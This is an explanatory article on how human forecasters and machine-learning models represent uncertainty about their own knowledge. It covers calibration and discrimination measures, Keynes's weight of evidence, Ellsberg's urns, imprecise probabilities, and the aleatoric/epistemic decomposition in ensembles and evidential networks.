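# How models and human forecasters estimate the size of their own ignorance

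## Being unsure and lacking competence: the distinction and how it is measured

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% for how likely a forecaster thinks an outcome is. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts and bookmakers make such forecasts, and so do language models when a user asks how sure they are of an answer. The number expresses first-order uncertainty, which is how unsure the forecaster is about the outcome. It leaves out second-order uncertainty, which is how unsure the forecaster is about the right probability. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines metacognition as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. Psychologists study this capacity in people, and AI researchers now ask how much of it language models have.

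### Three questions with the same answer

The two kinds of uncertainty come apart most visibly where the forecasts agree. Suppose that somebody answers "50%" to each of these questions:

- (a) Will this coin land heads? Thousands of earlier tosses show that it is fair.
- (b) Will this coin land heads? It comes from a box in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails.
- (c) Does every Noetherian ring have finite Krull dimension? The forecaster has never studied abstract algebra and does not know what either term means.

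The forecaster knows everything relevant about the fair coin. The chance of heads is one half, and further study of the coin won't improve that estimate. For the coin from the box, 50% is a reasonable summary of the box but wrong for every coin in it, because each coin's true chance of heads is either 0 or 1. A single toss reveals which. The answer to the algebra question is no, and a specialist could give it at once. The forecaster said 50% only because they had to name a number and had no reason to lean either way, so the figure contains no information about rings.

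Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance, like that of a fair coin, aleatoric, and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic. Philosophers speak of the weight of evidence behind a probability. Most people sense the difference without knowing these terms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl observed in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) that everyone agrees on 50% for an ordinary coin, but most would hesitate to give a definite figure for a coin made in a gambler's basement.

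The distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns also separates the box coin from the algebra question. A known unknown is a missing piece of information that the forecaster can name; an unknown unknown is a possibility or gap that the forecaster has not thought of. In *Known and Unknown*, a memoir named after a remark he made as US defence secretary in 2002, Donald Rumsfeld gives the extent of Iran's nuclear programme as an example of the first and the attacks of September 11 as an example of the second. The box coin is a known unknown, since the forecaster can say exactly what is missing and how to get it. The algebra question combines the two. The forecaster knows that the answer is missing, but the facts that would decide it, and even the kind of fact to look for, are unknown unknowns to anyone outside the field. Rumsfeld also recalls intelligence briefers who mistook their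 own ignorance for a low probability. They had no information about a possible missile activity and inferred that there was none.

### Why the difference matters

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two coins to show what a forecast of one toss leaves out. Both coins have a 50% chance of landing heads on one toss, but the forecasts differ for two tosses. The fair coin gives each of the four possible sequences a 25% chance, while the box coin, which always lands the same way, has a 50% chance of two heads, a 50% chance of two tails and no chance of a mixed result. Suppose someone collects £1 for every head over ten tosses and chooses which coin to use before each toss. Using only the fair coin earns £5 on average. A better plan is to start with the box coin, then keep using it if it lands heads or switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. That plan earns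 £10 half the time and an average of £4.50 the other half, or £7.25 overall. The extra £2.25 comes entirely from knowing that the 50% forecast for the box coin, unlike the one for the fair coin, can be improved by observing a toss.

The effect also appears in trained systems. Osband and his colleagues at DeepMind compared seven ways of training neural networks to give probabilities on artificial classification problems. The seven methods did almost equally well on single predictions, but on sets of ten predictions scored jointly, the worst method's error was about 45% higher than the best one's. A method's performance at choosing repeatedly and learning from the payoffs correlated with its score on joint predictions, but not significantly with its score on single ones.

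The distinction matters more when bets are large or repeated. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes one agent who believes that a coin lands heads two times in three, and another who thinks it two-thirds likely that the coin always lands heads and one-third likely that it always lands tails. Both give tails on the next toss a chance of 1 in 3. For ten tails in a row, the first agent's figure is 1 in 59,049, while the second's is still 1 in 3. Spreading a stake over ten tosses therefore reduces the risk only if the first agent is right. A gambler faces a different risk with the algebra question, because the people who accept an open offer of even odds will mostly be those who know the answer.

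This is also why the distinction matters when deciding whether to defer to others. Nobody can do better than 50% on the fair coin, so asking others doesn't help. On the box coin, the forecaster should believe any honest person who has seen it land once, expert or not. On the algebra question, the forecaster should defer to an algebraist, but must first recognise that the question is about algebra and that algebraists can answer it. A language model with access to a search engine is in much the same position. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that such a model needs a sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust a source that conflicts with what it already holds. They consider a single confidence score insufficient because a model may be unsure for different reasons. It should ask for clarification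 if the question is ambiguous, but search if it has forgotten a fact.

### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

Researchers judge probability forecasts mainly by their calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out true. Discrimination, which psychologists also call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

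The most common overall measure, the Brier score, mixes the two. To compute it, take the stated probability *f*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all forecasts. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score because earlier scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to predict something other than what they expected. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they say 60%, and 0.40 if they say 100% to sound decisive.

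In one of Brier's examples, a forecaster gave probabilities of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, although 30% was exactly the right frequency. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so these two figures are double what the formula above gives.)

The table shows three invented people who each answer 100 open-ended quiz questions, get 60 right, and state how sure they are of each answer. Its columns follow a standard breakdown of the Brier score, set out in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), in which the score equals the variance of the outcomes plus the calibration error minus the resolution. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right at that confidence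 level. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall 60%.

| | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% on all 100 answers (60 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Cara | 90% on her 60 right answers, 80% on her 40 wrong ones | 0.262 | 0.24 | 0.262 | 1.00 |

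Ann is perfectly calibrated because she gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. But she has no discrimination, because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong, so it doesn't help a listener decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues make this point with the same figure of 0.6.

Cara, whose confidence pattern comes from an example by Fleming and Lau, is the reverse case. She is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet her confidence perfectly separates her right answers, which she rates 90%, from her wrong ones, which she rates 80%. Anyone who has seen her record could make her score perfect by reading her "90%" as 100% and her "80%" as zero. No such translation would help Ann, because an outsider with enough past data can correct poor calibration but cannot add discrimination that the confidence ratings lack.

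The last column, AUROC, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve from signal detection. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interprets it for medical tests as the chance that a diseased patient ranks above a healthy one. For example, if right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% and wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in 5 of the 6 possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For language models answering factual questions, Yona and colleagues find published values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, though the studies they cite include models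 as old as GPT-4. At values in that range, a model that avoids errors by declining to answer also withholds many right answers.

None of these measures separates the three 50% answers. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. A long run of such forecasts would look equally well calibrated for box coins and fair coins, because both would land heads half the time. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a calibrated predictor may give 50% either because it has identified a coin as fair or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases.

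### Three abilities that look alike

"Knowing what one doesn't know" can mean at least three things: knowing one's average error rate, knowing which of one's answers are wrong, and knowing that a whole subject is beyond one's competence. A forecaster can have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The following sections cover them in turn.

Knowing one's average error rate is the least demanding kind of self-knowledge, and a researcher can test it with one question at the end of an experiment. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes asking people what percentage of a list of face-name pairs they remembered correctly; someone who says 75% and got 75% is calibrated. Ann would pass this test but fail any test of knowing which answers are wrong, which requires a confidence rating for every answer. One overall self-rating is not enough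 because, as Fleming and Lau point out, a man who rates his memory far above his test results may be unaware of his lapses or merely reluctant to give himself a low mark.

Competence in a whole subject is harder to test, and researchers have done less to measure it. Katyal and Fleming (2024) write in *The future of metacognition research* that most work on confidence concerns "local" judgements of single answers, and that methods for studying "global" beliefs about one's abilities have lagged behind. Questionnaires are circular because they rely on people's ability to judge themselves. Someone who reports a good memory may have one, or may have a poor memory and judge it badly.

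Discrimination doesn't help within a subject the forecaster can't follow at all. Someone who guesses on every question gets some right by luck and can't know which ones. The non-mathematician answering a hundred yes/no questions about rings should have an AUROC of about 0.5 however self-aware he is, though he can still know that his answers in this field are guesses.

The reverse problem appears when a test mixes subjects. For example, a student might give 90% confidence to each of 100 history answers and get 90 right, then give 50% to each of 100 algebra answers and get 50 right. Her AUROC within each subject is 0.5, because her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Over all 200 answers it is 0.74, which is well within the range reported for language models. The higher score comes entirely from knowing that she is worse at algebra.

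Human forecasters can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Their confidence also varied sensibly from question to question. But their ratings of their own expertise on each question had no strong relation to accuracy or calibration. This is only weak evidence about whether people know the limits of their competence, because the forecasters could read up on a topic for weeks and few of the questions were probably as opaque to them as ring theory is to a beginner.

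A language model's confidence may also reflect only a general sense of which questions are difficult. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six sets covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Where two models disagreed, the more confident one was hardly more likely to do better, and this small advantage disappeared after adjusting for the models' overall success rates. A model's predictions about itself matched another model's performance about as well as its own. A model may therefore get a decent AUROC by recognising questions that most models get wrong, without knowing its own particular gaps. The test was coarse because it recorded only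 a yes or no for each question. On three of the six sets, a simple statistical classifier that used the model's written reasoning about its confidence did better than the model's yes or no, so the reasoning evidently contained some information that the final answers left out.

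## Why a single probability does not show how little it rests on

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes argued that a probability leaves out something a decision-maker may need, which is how much relevant evidence it rests on, whichever way that evidence points. He called this the weight of an argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared weight to the sum of the evidence for and against, and probability to the difference. In his example, one urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another contains them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for either urn, but the weight is greater for the first.

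Keynes denied that weight is the chance that a probability is correct. A probability based on scanty evidence can be exactly right for that evidence, and later discoveries don't make it a mistake. He also denied that more weight always means a smaller margin of error. In one of his examples, a quantity may be anything from 5 to 9 until further evidence rules out 6 and 7, which increases the likely error of the best guess even though the forecaster knows more. Keynes kept the idea of weight, though he could not think of a clear case in which it should change a decision and found no principle for when to stop gathering evidence. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that in his *General Theory* he warned against giving much weight to "very uncertain" matters, and explained in a footnote that he did not mean very improbable ones.

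Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory estimates how the venture will turn out and also judges how good that estimate is. The decision, he argued, depends as much on the second judgement as on the first. An insurer can pool thousands of fires into a predictable cost, but the manufacturer has no large class of similar cases to draw on. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

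In 1958, the philosopher Karl Popper used the same gap to object to the subjective theory of probability, which treats probability as a measure of a person's partial knowledge. An appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* discusses the objection. Under this theory, for someone who knows nothing about a penny, the probability of heads on some future toss is 1/2. It is still 1/2 after that person receives ideal evidence, such as a report of millions of tosses, half of which landed heads. By the usual test, evidence is relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability, so the report counts as irrelevant. Popper called this the "paradox of ideal evidence" and thought that the subjective theory could not solve it.

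### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, showed that the difference affects what people choose. He was testing the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which imply that a rational person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of one ball wins $100, and Ellsberg asked four questions:

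1. In Urn I, would you rather bet on red or on black?
2. In Urn II, would you rather bet on red or on black?
3. Would you rather bet on red from Urn I or red from Urn II?
4. Would you rather bet on black from Urn I or black from Urn II?

Most people are indifferent on the first two questions and choose Urn II on the other two. If their choices reveal probabilities, red and black must each be less than 50% likely from Urn I. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. A small minority prefer Urn I both times, and their probabilities add up to more than 100%.

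His other well-known example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. All four bets in the table pay the same prize.

| Bet | Winning colours | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring I to II means that *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and subtracting *y* from both sides leaves *b* > *r*, so no probabilities fit both choices. Bets III and IV are I and II with a prize for yellow added to each. The choices therefore also break what Savage called the sure-thing principle, which holds that a prize common to two bets should not affect the choice between them.

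Ellsberg described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and thought that many reasonable people would stand by it on reflection. His evidence came from informal questioning, though he also cited supporting results from an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the pattern robust but mentions later experiments in which it was rarer. It also reports a rival explanation by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. People who offer bets in everyday life often know something that the other side doesn't, so a person may be suspicious of the urn out of habit. Someone who suspects a trick can avoid Urn I and still have ordinary probabilities. The choices Ellsberg described are therefore better evidence that people notice weight than that weight should guide them.

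### Distributions and resilience

The most direct way to record second-order uncertainty about a coin is to give a probability to each possible value of its chance of heads. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each head adds 1 to *a*, and each tail adds 1 to *b*. Under Beta(1, 1), every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which suits a coin that nobody has tossed. Beta(500, 500) suits a coin that has been tossed about a thousand times and landed heads half the time. Both average 50%, but a head on the next toss raises the first average to 2/3 (66.7%) and the second only to 501/1001 (50.05%).

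Popper's paradox loses much of its force because the report of a million tosses changes many probabilities, such as the probability of ten heads in a row, even though it doesn't change the probability of heads on a single toss.

Choosing a distribution still assumes more than an ignorant person knows. Beta(½, ½) is another standard choice for an untested coin, and it moves to 75% after one head instead of 66.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related example from climate science. Someone who does not know how fast ice falls through a cloud also does not know how long it stays there, but cannot treat both all speeds and all times as equally likely. A distribution can also widen as evidence is added, as Keynes said, so its narrowness does not measure the weight of the evidence. A forecaster who starts from Beta(1, 10) expects heads 9% of the time, with a standard deviation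 of 8.3 percentage points. One head raises the average to 17% and the standard deviation to 10.3 points.

Resilience is a probability's stability under new evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measured it as one minus the largest change that any finding in a chosen set would cause. If the set contains only the possible results of the next toss, the untested coin's 50% has a resilience of 0.83 and the well-tested coin's has 0.9995. The philosopher James Joyce connected weight with this kind of stability in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). Only the size of the expected change matters, because a forecaster who expected the probability to rise should have raised it already. For the untested coin, with its Beta(1, 1) distribution, the next toss is equally likely to move the probability to 66.7% or 33.3%, which average 50%.

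Resilience depends on which set of findings is considered. The 50% for a fair coin stays the same after any number of practice tosses, but changes once someone sees how the coin landed. Specifying the findings helps distinguish two earlier examples, the coin from the box and the question about Noetherian rings. A distribution treats them identically, since the coin always lands heads or never does, and the statement about rings is either true or false. But one toss would settle the question about the coin and have no bearing on the statement about rings, which an algebraist could settle in a sentence.

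### The argument that second-order uncertainty is idle

Keynes's failure to find a practical use for weight has a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a bet pays £10 if a coin lands heads.

1. If the chance of heads is *p*, the bet is worth £10 × *p* on average.
2. If *p* is uncertain, the bet is worth the average of £10 × *p* over all the possible values of *p*, weighted by how likely each one is.
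3. That average equals £10 times the average *p*.
4. A rational person takes the bet with the highest expected value.
5. Two coins with the same average probability therefore deserve the same bet, however much evidence lies behind each.

Knight accepted this for a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each. That man would have to bet as if the chances were equal, even if someone else knew that three in four balls were red. Most of Ellsberg's subjects in effect reject step 4. But someone who accepts all five steps can still hold that second-order uncertainty matters, because the conclusion that it doesn't also requires the premise that every decision is equivalent to a single bet like this one.

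The next table tests that premise. Its last column gives the most it would be worth paying to watch a practice toss before calling a toss, if a correct call wins £10.

| Coin | Chance of heads | After one head | Ten heads in a row | Value of one practice toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested, Beta(500, 500) | 50% | 50.05% | 1 in 979 | £0.005 |
| Untested, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 66.7% | 1 in 11 | £1.67 |
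| From the box | 50% | 100% | 1 in 2 | £5.00 |

Repeated bets plainly differ. A defender of the argument can correctly answer that ten heads in a row is one event with one probability, so a bet on it is still a single bet. But nobody could work out that probability from the 50% alone. The information about weight is in the probabilities of combined events, so a forecaster who reports only the chance of the next toss leaves it out.

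The practice toss also shows when to stop gathering evidence, a question Keynes raised. Without a practice toss, the forecaster wins £5 on average. With the untested coin, one toss raises this to £6.67 and three raise it to £7, but no number of tosses can raise it above £7.50, because the coin may turn out to be nearly fair. The forecaster should stop when more tosses would cost more than they add, but working this out sometimes requires looking more than one toss ahead. A second toss adds nothing on its own, because it either confirms the call or leaves the forecaster undecided, but a second and third together add 33p.

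Even for a single bet, deciding whom to trust requires knowing the weight of each person's evidence. Suppose one adviser puts a coin's chance of heads at 50% and another puts it at 70%, each reporting the share of heads in their own tosses. If the first has seen 1,000 tosses and the second ten, their pooled record is 507 heads in 1,010, or 50.2%. If the first has seen ten and the second 1,000, the pooled record is 705 heads in 1,010, or 69.8%. Averaging the two opinions gives 60% in both cases. In practice, advisers seldom have such tidy records. Knight observed that people instead judge one another's past decisions, and judge a man's powers within a more or less defined field. He thought business success depended largely on such judgements.

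The argument therefore holds for a single bet that cannot wait, made by someone with nobody to consult.

### Ranges of probabilities and their critics

Other theorists give up the single number and represent belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The members all give a coin known to be fair a 50% chance of heads, but their opinions on an untested coin range from 0% to 100%. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3 and that of blue lies anywhere between 0 and 2/3. A cautious person might rank bets by their lowest possible chance of winning. Those chances are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for bets I to IV, so this person chooses I over II and IV over III, as many people do.

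Ranges also let a forecaster suspend judgement. Someone with a precise probability must find at least one side of every bet acceptable, because if one side loses on average, the other gains. Someone with a range can refuse both sides, which is sensible when a stranger offers a bet on a subject they know little about, such as ring theory. The width of the range is only a rough guide to the weight of the evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. William Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* nevertheless defends a measure based on width, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg had suggested, and uses it to answer Popper's paradox.

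Critics object that ranges can widen as evidence comes in, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a statement the forecaster knows nothing about, such as the one about rings. An algebraist writes the statement on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and hides all other markings. Before the toss, the forecaster gives heads a probability of exactly 50%. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Heads must now have the same probability as the statement, which is anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up. White concludes that a forecaster who is bound to end up with the full range should have started with it.

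Defenders reply that the label is informative, since the algebraist, who knows that the statement is false, can tell from it that the coin landed tails. They add that the two results produce different states of mind, because the committee members who believe the statement expect heads if it faces up and tails if its denial does. Eva and Stern report in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories. These replies make dilation less strange but don't remove the problem it creates for decisions. Someone with a precise probability never expects free information to make a decision worse, but a cautious forecaster with a range might prefer not to look at the coin before betting on heads, because looking lowers the worst-case chance of winning from 50% to zero.

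Inertia is a more serious problem for anyone who starts from complete ignorance. Suppose that a coin lands either heads 75% of the time or tails 75% of the time. Each head triples the odds that it is the heads-favouring coin, so a committee member who began at 1% reaches 99.8% after ten heads. But the full range includes members who began arbitrarily close to zero, and some of them remain close to zero after any run of heads, so the range stays at 0% to 100%. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from the full range and recommended ranges that stop just short of the extremes. A range of 1% to 99% would shrink to between 99.8% and almost 100% after the same ten heads.

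The choice of 1% is then hard to justify. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, and White raise this problem for people who adopt ranges out of respect for the evidence. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, a forecaster who believes only what the evidence supports gets stuck with the starting range, and ways of escaping it seem to go beyond the evidence. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of ranges avoids inertia.

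A range of probabilities can also fail to settle a decision. In a version of an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, a person is offered two bets on an untested coin, one after the other. Bet A loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and bet B wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Depending on the probability of heads, the expected value of each bet runs from −£10 to £15, so refusing either seems permissible. But accepting both guarantees a profit of £5. Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both, then conceded in an erratum that one kind of rule does. Others reply that a theory may permit both refusals, and that this kind of rule leads to odd choices in other cases. The problem is mildest for someone who knows in advance that both bets are coming, because the pair is worth £5 whatever the probability of heads.

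### Keeping the number and reporting its resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis (2020) argues that a forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should report 0.37 and add how far it might move, for instance by a factor of two after another hour's thought. People often show doubt in conversation by being vague, but replacing 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", he says, throws information away. The loss can be substantial, since rounding 12% to 10% before multiplying it by other estimates makes the final figure a sixth too low.

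Lewis objects to vague wording, and a formal range with stated ends is not vague in that way. But under his proposal, the forecaster still gives a best guess for decisions that cannot wait, and the listener learns whether more research might be worthwhile. The forecaster must also say what would change the figure. For the question about rings, an hour's thought is a poor choice, since a beginner might think for an hour and still say 50%. It would be more useful to say "50%, but an algebraist could move me to nearly 0% or nearly 100% in a minute".

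## Separating chance from ignorance: aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A person can add a remark about resilience to a forecast, and machine-learning researchers want a model to do something similar for every prediction. They try to split its uncertainty into two numbers, one for aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, and one for epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. More data or a better model would reduce the epistemic part. The aleatoric part, which also covers questions with several valid answers, would remain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the word's meaning as of the toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

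The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. They first described two ideas of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief, according to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023). Modellers later applied them to two parts of a single model's uncertainty and proposed that the parts add up to the total.

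### Dividing one bit

The standard method for adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty measures uncertainty by entropy. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%, and zero when the outcome is certain. Suppose a forecaster has several hypotheses about a coin, each with its own chance of heads, and weights them by plausibility.

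1. Average the hypotheses' probabilities and take the entropy of that average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each hypothesis's own probability, then average those entropies. This is the aleatoric part, since it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew which hypothesis was true.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The remainder is the epistemic part.

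The remainder is the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis, which is how many bits the outcome would reveal, on average, about which hypothesis is true. So total entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information. The table applies this to four cases that all produce a forecast of 50%.

| Case | Possible chances of heads | Total (bits) | Chance (bits) | Ignorance (bits) |
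|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin from the box | 0% or 100%, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three equally trusted models | 90%, 50% or 10% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Untested coin | anything from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

For the three models, the separate entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. The other 0.35 bits come from their disagreement.

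The last row is counterintuitive. Most people would say they know less about the untested coin than about the coin from the box, yet the untested coin's ignorance figure is much lower. This is because mutual information measures how much we would learn about a coin from one toss, and a single toss of the box coin reveals everything we don't know about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise a similar objection to measuring ignorance by the variance of the possible probabilities, which is not highest when all of them are equally likely. Neither measure can replace Keynes's weight of evidence.

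### Where the hypotheses come from

An ordinary neural network gives one probability for each possible answer. It represents only one hypothesis, so there is no disagreement to measure and all its uncertainty counts as chance. Researchers have three main ways to get more hypotheses from a network.

The Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution over the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use Bayes' theorem to give more probability to the settings of those weights that fit the training data. Each setting is a hypothesis, and its prediction counts in the average in proportion to its probability. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large network, so researchers sample settings from an approximation. In one popular version, called dropout, they switch off randomly chosen units of the network each time it processes an input. Fifty passes over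 the same photograph give fifty slightly different predictions to put into the formula.

A deep ensemble is simpler. The researcher trains several copies of the network from different random starting weights and treats them as equally plausible, hoping they will agree where the training data settle the answer and disagree where they don't. Researchers commonly apply the same entropy formula however they get the predictions, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses it for language models.

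Evidential deep learning needs only a single pass through one network, rather than running many. A network that answers yes/no questions normally outputs the probability of yes. An evidential network instead outputs the parameters *a* and *b* of a Beta distribution over that probability. It might give Beta(500, 500) for a coin it has learned is fair and Beta(1, 1) for something unfamiliar. The formula then splits the uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

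### Agreement on a wrong answer

All these methods measure ignorance as disagreement among hypotheses, so they fail when every hypothesis is wrong in the same way. Suppose three models each give an event a 90% chance when the true chance is 10%. Because the models agree, the methods count all 0.47 bits of total uncertainty as chance and none as ignorance.

Johnson and colleagues produced this failure on an artificial problem in which the chance of a "yes" varied with a single input, slowly in some places and rapidly in others. They trained several methods on many examples. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to possible curves) both fitted the wrong curve near an input of 0 and gave low uncertainty there. More examples could not help, because the true curve was not among those the methods could represent or had considered plausible. An evidential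 network made the opposite mistake, giving high uncertainty near an input of 2, where it fitted the curve well. Only their own method, which needs two independent answers to each question, gave uncertainty that matched the actual error.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that this failure stems from the usual assumption that the truth is among the candidate hypotheses, and they see no practical way to measure doubt about that assumption. They argue that it is fairly safe for neural networks, which are flexible enough to represent almost any pattern. Gruber and colleagues reject this argument because flexibility doesn't help when a relevant input is missing or badly measured. Johnson and colleagues add that even the largest models probably fit some regions poorly.

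An ensemble's disagreement can also reflect how its members were trained instead of their epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for two kinds of training. In the first, models are trained across many data sets to predict from whatever examples they receive. If that training has a single best solution, every member converges on it and disagreement falls to zero, even where epistemic uncertainty remains. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of this uncertainty fell about a thousandfold while the true value stayed flat. In the second, networks are trained to fit one data set exactly. Their disagreement is left over from the random starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the disagreement's variance. Agreement in an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low, and the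 size of a disagreement means little until someone has checked it against actual errors.

### What evidential networks learn

Another difficulty with evidential networks is that their training data contain outcomes but never the correct *a* and *b*. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyse the two usual ways of training on outcomes alone.

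One way to train the network scores only the average of its Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both average 50%, so they always get the same score, and training doesn't favour either. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the same data from different starting weights, *a* and *b* varied widely. The other way scores every probability in the distribution separately and averages the scores. Any spread includes probabilities that score worse than the best one, so the best-scoring distribution puts all its weight on a single point. Such a distribution expresses no ignorance at all, however few examples the network has seen. Bengs and colleagues have proved more generally that minimising such losses does not push a network to represent its ignorance faithfully.

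Developers usually deal with this by adding a penalty for narrow distributions. Jürgens and colleagues show that the penalty in effect fixes a total "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. The developer sets the size of that budget by choosing the penalty's strength, so the resulting figures have no absolute meaning. For comparison, the researchers measured how much an ordinary network's predictions varied when they retrained it on 100 fresh samples of the same size from an artificial problem. The evidential networks' distributions were far from this variation at every penalty strength tried, both where there were training data and where there were none.

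*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution that a large family of these methods trains a network to output. If the true chance of yes is *p*, the target is Beta(1 + *νp*, 1 + *ν*(1 − *p*)), where *ν* is a constant that the developer chooses. For a fair coin and *ν* = 10, the target is Beta(6, 6), which splits into 0.94 bits of chance and 0.06 of ignorance. With *ν* = 100, it is Beta(51, 51), which splits into 0.99 bits of chance and 0.01 of ignorance. The formula does not include the number of tosses in the training data, so the target is the same after a hundred tosses as after a million. In tests on real data, measured ignorance stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

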